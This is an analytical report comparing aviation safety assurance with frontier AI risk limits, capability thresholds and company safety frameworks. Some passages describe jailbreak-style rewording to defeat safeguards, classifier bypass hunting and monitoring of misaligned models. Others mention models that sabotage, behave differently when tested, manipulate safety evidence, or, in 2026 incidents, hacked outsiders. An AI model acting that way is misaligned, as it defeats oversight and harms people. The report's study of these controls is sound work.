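Aviation's software levels were not designed for deliberate misuse. An attacker looks for the bad inputs that ordinary users meet only by chance. If a safeguard blocks 999 harmful requests in 1,000, someone who tries 1,000 differently worded requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Once a wording works, others can copy it. In the power cut example, the chance of getting the model's help could rise from 0.2 to nearly 1 within a day, which would raise the best estimate of the whole attack's probability from 0.0003 to 0.0015, above a limit of 0.001.

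This is a strong reason not to give safeguards a fixed failure probability. A limit on the final harm still makes sense, because people can decide how many power cuts they will tolerate regardless of what causes them. Estimating the risk is harder, partly because the relevant knowledge is split. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about potential attackers.

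The nuclear industry partly avoids the problem with a *design basis threat*, the worst credible attack that a plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest exploring the same idea for AI, though they doubt that anyone could list enough threats to cover its many uses. The EU Code already takes a similar approach to model theft by requiring each provider to specify which attackers its security should stop. Such a requirement resembles an assurance level more than a probability, because inspectors can check the defence against a defined attacker without knowing how often that attacker will strike.

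Aviation regulators also had an accident record from which they could derive the 10⁻⁹ limit. Frontier AI has had few incidents, and people disagree about which ones to attribute to a model. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write a scam email that he could have written himself, it is debatable whether the AI caused the fraud.

Without a history, it is harder to claim that a numerical limit reflects what the technology can achieve, but a society can still choose a limit based on its values. Bloomfield and Rushby regard tolerable risk as a social and political question about who bears the risk and who benefits. NDTV reported that Russell has also appealed to governments to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

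Any limit on the increase in risk also needs an agreed starting point. If each new model may add no more than two percentage points to the annual chance of a major cyberattack, ten companies could each release a model that adds one point and stay within the limit, while the total risk rose by ten points. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if the baseline includes the models that rivals are expected to release, each company could justify its own recklessness by pointing to its rivals' recklessness.

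The third difference is that frontier models change faster. An airliner's flight control software can stay much the same for years, and engineers assess each change. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench. By the time Murray and colleagues ran their study later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. An expert panel that needs months for one scenario may finish after the model it is assessing has a successor.

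Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts about levels of skill, so assessing a new model requires only a new benchmark score. The estimates can still go out of date if defenders improve or criminals change their methods. Once a model solves every task, the benchmark cannot distinguish it from a more capable successor.

A risk limit does not go out of date when a new model appears. Capability thresholds and required safeguards are more likely to, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues want a risk limit to guide them. But someone has to keep revising the estimate that connects the limit to the thresholds and safeguards. The EU Code requires providers to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks no longer work.

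On balance, a top-level risk limit still makes sense despite all three differences, but the evidence for whether a model meets it is much weaker than in aviation. Koessler and colleagues take a similar view. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they want limits to inform decisions about releases and capability thresholds, but not to determine them. For example, a company whose estimate exceeds the limit could be required to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests.

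### Using a number that nobody trusts

Murray and colleagues argue that uncertain estimates are worth publishing because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts might both call the risk of an AI-assisted power cut "moderate" and believe they agree. If they fill in the table of five steps, one may get 0.0003 and the other 0.000003. They may then find that they agree on three steps, but that the second expert thinks criminals are a tenth as likely to try and a tenth as likely to get into the office network. They can look for evidence on those two points. Ashmore made a similar case for rough figures in software.

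This benefit does not require an accurate total, or even a limit to compare it with. The danger comes when a company uses the total to decide whether it may release a model. Koessler and colleagues expect that companies facing a strict limit will be tempted to produce low estimates, and that the calculation will give those estimates "an added veneer of plausibility".

The table shows how easy that would be. If an analyst halves each of the five best estimates, every one stays well within its range, but the total falls by a factor of 32, from 0.0003 to about 0.000009. A reviewer checking one step at a time might find nothing to object to. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, including people from outside the company. An assessor who sees only one step has less opportunity to steer the total, although five slightly optimistic assessors would produce the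 same result.

A company can also make an estimate less misleading by stating how confident it is. For the power cut, it would state with about 79% confidence that the annual risk is below one in a thousand, if the errors in the five steps are independent. A regulator could reasonably find that confidence too low.

For the extinction limits, the risk from a mistaken argument would far exceed the calculated risk. Suppose a company calculates an annual risk of one in a billion but accepts one chance in a thousand that its reasoning is wrong and the true risk is one in a thousand per year. This doubt alone contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the annual risk, a hundred times the more lenient of Russell's limits. To reduce this to the limit of 10⁻⁸, the company would have to be 99.999% sure of its reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby think that current methods for assessing models whose inner workings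 nobody understands, such as random testing and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, give very low confidence.

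## Capability thresholds and safeguard levels at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies use capability thresholds to choose a model's safeguards without waiting for trustworthy risk estimates. Each threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer commits to stronger safeguards for any model that has it. As with aviation's software levels, a grade determines the work required, and nobody has to claim a failure rate. But an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator, whereas AI companies write their own thresholds and judge for themselves whether a model has reached one.

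### What triggers a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI can do | What a developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
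| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need | Even well-resourced attackers are not significantly more likely to cause one |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams | Neither users, nor insiders, nor the AI itself are likely to cause a catastrophe |

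Anthropic calls the two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. In 2026 it found that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The thresholds differ in whom the model helps. For CB-1, this might be someone with an undergraduate science degree. For CB-2, it is a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars, which would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Nobody can ask such a team to build a weapon as a test, so the CB-2 finding has to rest on indirect evidence.

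The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to define. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve, or seem about to improve, twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The second condition also requires that automation is a plausible cause and that further acceleration looks likely. The doubling refers to the pace of capability gains, not to researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

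Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI doubled the pace of progress while other causes halved it, because the overall pace would stay the same.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, grades models separately in areas such as cybersecurity. A model graded High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one graded Critical needs them during development as well. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, so its safeguards had to cover work inside the company as well as use by customers.

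Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as abilities that could create a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. In the 2025 version, a model that reaches one needs a safety case before its public launch. DeepMind's own governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough.

### Grading ability instead of consequences

An aviation software level depends on the effects of a failure, so engineers know the level before anyone writes the code. AI developers can forecast a model's abilities, but they can measure them only once training has produced a model to test. They may therefore learn that a model needed better protection against theft only after it exists.

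Anthropic's four thresholds all concern catastrophes, so they differ less in the severity of the harm than in who or what could cause it. Reliability also has a different effect. A model that gives a criminal accurate instructions is more dangerous than one that gets them wrong, so making a model more dependable can increase the risk of misuse.

Because thresholds are defined by abilities, developers sometimes have little evidence for deciding whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the automated-research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, a cautious response similar to developing software to a higher assurance level when the proper level is in doubt.

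In November Anthropic announced that it had met the current threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. This judgment appears in the system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks.

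Both findings can be true, but which one applies affects whether Anthropic must get an external review. The July policy requires one when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. If only future models will cross it, the policy, read literally, does not yet require a review, even though the company has announced that the threshold is met. Software levels avoid this problem because they do not depend on forecasts.

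### From lists of safeguards to arguments

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was more like DO-178 than the current one. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with specific lists of controls. The company could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the existing thresholds. Before deploying a model that had passed a threshold, it had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and check that the model did not need stronger ones.

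For future models, Anthropic has dropped the lists as "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained, and separately describes its own plans. For known weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones. These include classifiers (separate models that screen dangerous requests and answers), access controls and rewards for people who find ways around the protections. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

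ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach to AI in cars and has the same drawback, because arguments are harder to audit than lists. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, whereas DO-178B stayed in force for 19 years before RTCA revised it. Frequent revision lets a company improve a young policy, but also lets it relax a requirement that has become inconvenient. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that the weapons threat at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees who could steal one added little to the risk. That reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic did not need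 anyone outside the company to accept it before making the change.

### Who checks, and who can refuse

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its experts write it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the decision rests partly on how little risk Anthropic adds to what competitors already create.

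Anthropic's internal reviewers could count as independent under DO-178C. The policy sets a stricter standard for external reviewers. Their organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers must have no close personal ties to anyone there. External reviewers see a nearly complete report and may publish their disagreements. However, they receive it up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic can decide before they finish. The company hopes to change this order later.

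About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. Like an audit against DO-178's objectives, the review checks whether people did the work, without judging whether the result is safe. Such checks can still find problems, as when Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy and found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and so might have underestimated them. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

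Outsiders can check a developer's reasoning as well as its conclusion. The commentator thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. A developer can reach the right conclusion with a weak argument, but the weakness matters more as models improve and the same argument has to support riskier decisions.

On 5 November 2026 METR published a review of how fast Anthropic's AI was improving, based on staff interviews and internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Anthropic removed much of the supporting detail from the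 review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the review harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster.

Anthropic has since gone further and begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with METR and the consultancy Accenture to embed auditors, whom it compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. The evaluators have comparable access but lack the supervisors' legal authority, since Anthropic hosts them voluntarily.

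Under Anthropic's policy, nobody outside the company can refuse approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to change this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would include risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, explains that regulators could then block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The proposed law would give regulators a power over AI developers like the one the FAA has over aircraft manufacturers.

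Laws such as California's SB 53 impose some requirements, which Anthropic addresses in separate compliance documents. Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi lists, objects that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. This gap is important if the most capable models stay inside the company for weeks or months before release.

### The dropped pledge to pause

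Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Its current policy commits it to delaying work in only two cases. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed, but the obligation ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Otherwise, Anthropic may pause but doesn't promise to.

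Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Aviation handles this problem through certification. A manufacturer that spends another year finishing its Level A work does not lose customers to a rival that skipped the work, because the rival cannot get its aircraft certified. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good one for regulation, but a much weaker reason to regard a particular model as safe enough, since a model is no less dangerous because another company has a worse one. The conditions will also be hard to apply because they require evidence about competitors'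 unreleased models, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information to tell whether the conditions are met.

Anthropic has still delayed work since dropping the pledge. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and said no safety incident had prompted the decision. The delay of at least six weeks is a real disadvantage in an industry where, as Mathur notes, only a few months often separate the leading American companies. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide what counts as sufficient progress.

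The company has also adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, but argues that even a short wait stops a model from starting immediately on its successor. An inspector with access to usage records could check whether a company had waited far more easily than whether its argument was strong. The waiting period resembles a DO-178 objective in being easy to check, but it has the same weakness, because nobody has measured how much a 14-day wait reduces the risk.

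### Hazards outside the model

Bloomfield and Rushby compared company and national frameworks with the way engineers develop critical systems. Engineers first describe the system's environment and what the system has to do. They then look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these address every hazard. After that, they specify, build and verify the system, and they use an assurance case to explain why these steps are enough.

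Bloomfield and Rushby found little of this in the frameworks they examined in 2024. Companies relied on weak evidence such as red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and they reduced risk by adjusting the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby likened this to a fox guarding the henhouse, and found no mention of guards or multiple layers of defence around the model.

The criticism was slightly too broad. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for four layers of defence: access limits, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a procedure for fixing newly discovered weaknesses. Most of these defences operate outside the main model. But they protect against kinds of misuse the company had already identified, and they do not address the complaint that frameworks lack a systematic search for hazards.

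Such a search is difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer does not know where people will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest analysing representative applications in detail. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they want regulation to focus on the deployed system and its setting, and they want developers to share their safety evidence with the people who build applications and let them connect external checks. They also consider existential threats remote and a distraction from the harm that fairly capable systems can already do. Many AI developers disagree, but hazard analysis is useful in either case, because engineers have to find a plausible route to even a remote catastrophe before they can block it.

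One application whose setting a company knows well is its own use of models to write code and do research. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) analyses this use in a form close to an assurance case. It examines specific routes by which a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause a catastrophe. The argument has eight main claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that the set of threats considered is sufficient, which corresponds to the engineers' check that their requirements cover every hazard. The safeguards include monitoring, isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should cover training too.

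Even a good analysis of the model can miss faults in its surroundings. After incidents in 2026 in which Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress that misconfiguration was a better explanation than the model's goals, according to Calvin's list. The company later backed away from this statement. If misconfiguration did contribute, the incidents support Bloomfield and Rushby's point, because a hazard analysis should include what a model could do in an incorrectly configured test environment.

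The Risk Report states its conclusions in words rather than probabilities. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four lines of evidence support this, two of which make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Like separately written programs, several moderate arguments can combine into a strong one only if they do not share a weakness. If two checks fail exactly when the model recognises that it is being tested, the second adds nothing. Anthropic lists models' awareness of testing among the limitations of its analysis.

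The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This may catch mistakes that people overlooked, but it is not an independent check, and Anthropic warns in its policy that highly capable AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their safety. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that AI-based checkers differ from the systems they monitor and be demonstrably more reliable. They also want assurance cases to include explicit counterarguments, so that the people writing them have to look for evidence that they are wrong.

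### Evidence that the safeguards work

Companies can test some safeguards by experiment. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system it had built with bounties on the biological weapons classifiers that ran from 20 April to 11 September.

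This is evidence that the company has become better at finding weaknesses, but it does not give the number that remain. The overlap between the two searches could provide a rough estimate. Suppose that the automated system finds 40 weaknesses and the outsiders find 30, of which 20 are the same. The system has then found two-thirds of the outsiders' weaknesses. If it finds two-thirds of all weaknesses, there are

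40 × 30 / 20 = 60

in total, and ten remain undiscovered. If the searches had only four weaknesses in common, the same calculation would give a total of 300, with 234 undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice some are probably hard for everyone, as some inputs were for Knight and Leveson's programmers, so the true number is likely to be higher.

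Even an accurate count of weaknesses would not give the probability that an attacker succeeds, because one may be enough. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which almost certainly made the company harder to attack. But a large number of fixes is a poor guide to how often the remaining faults will cause trouble, as Adams's IBM data showed for ordinary software faults.
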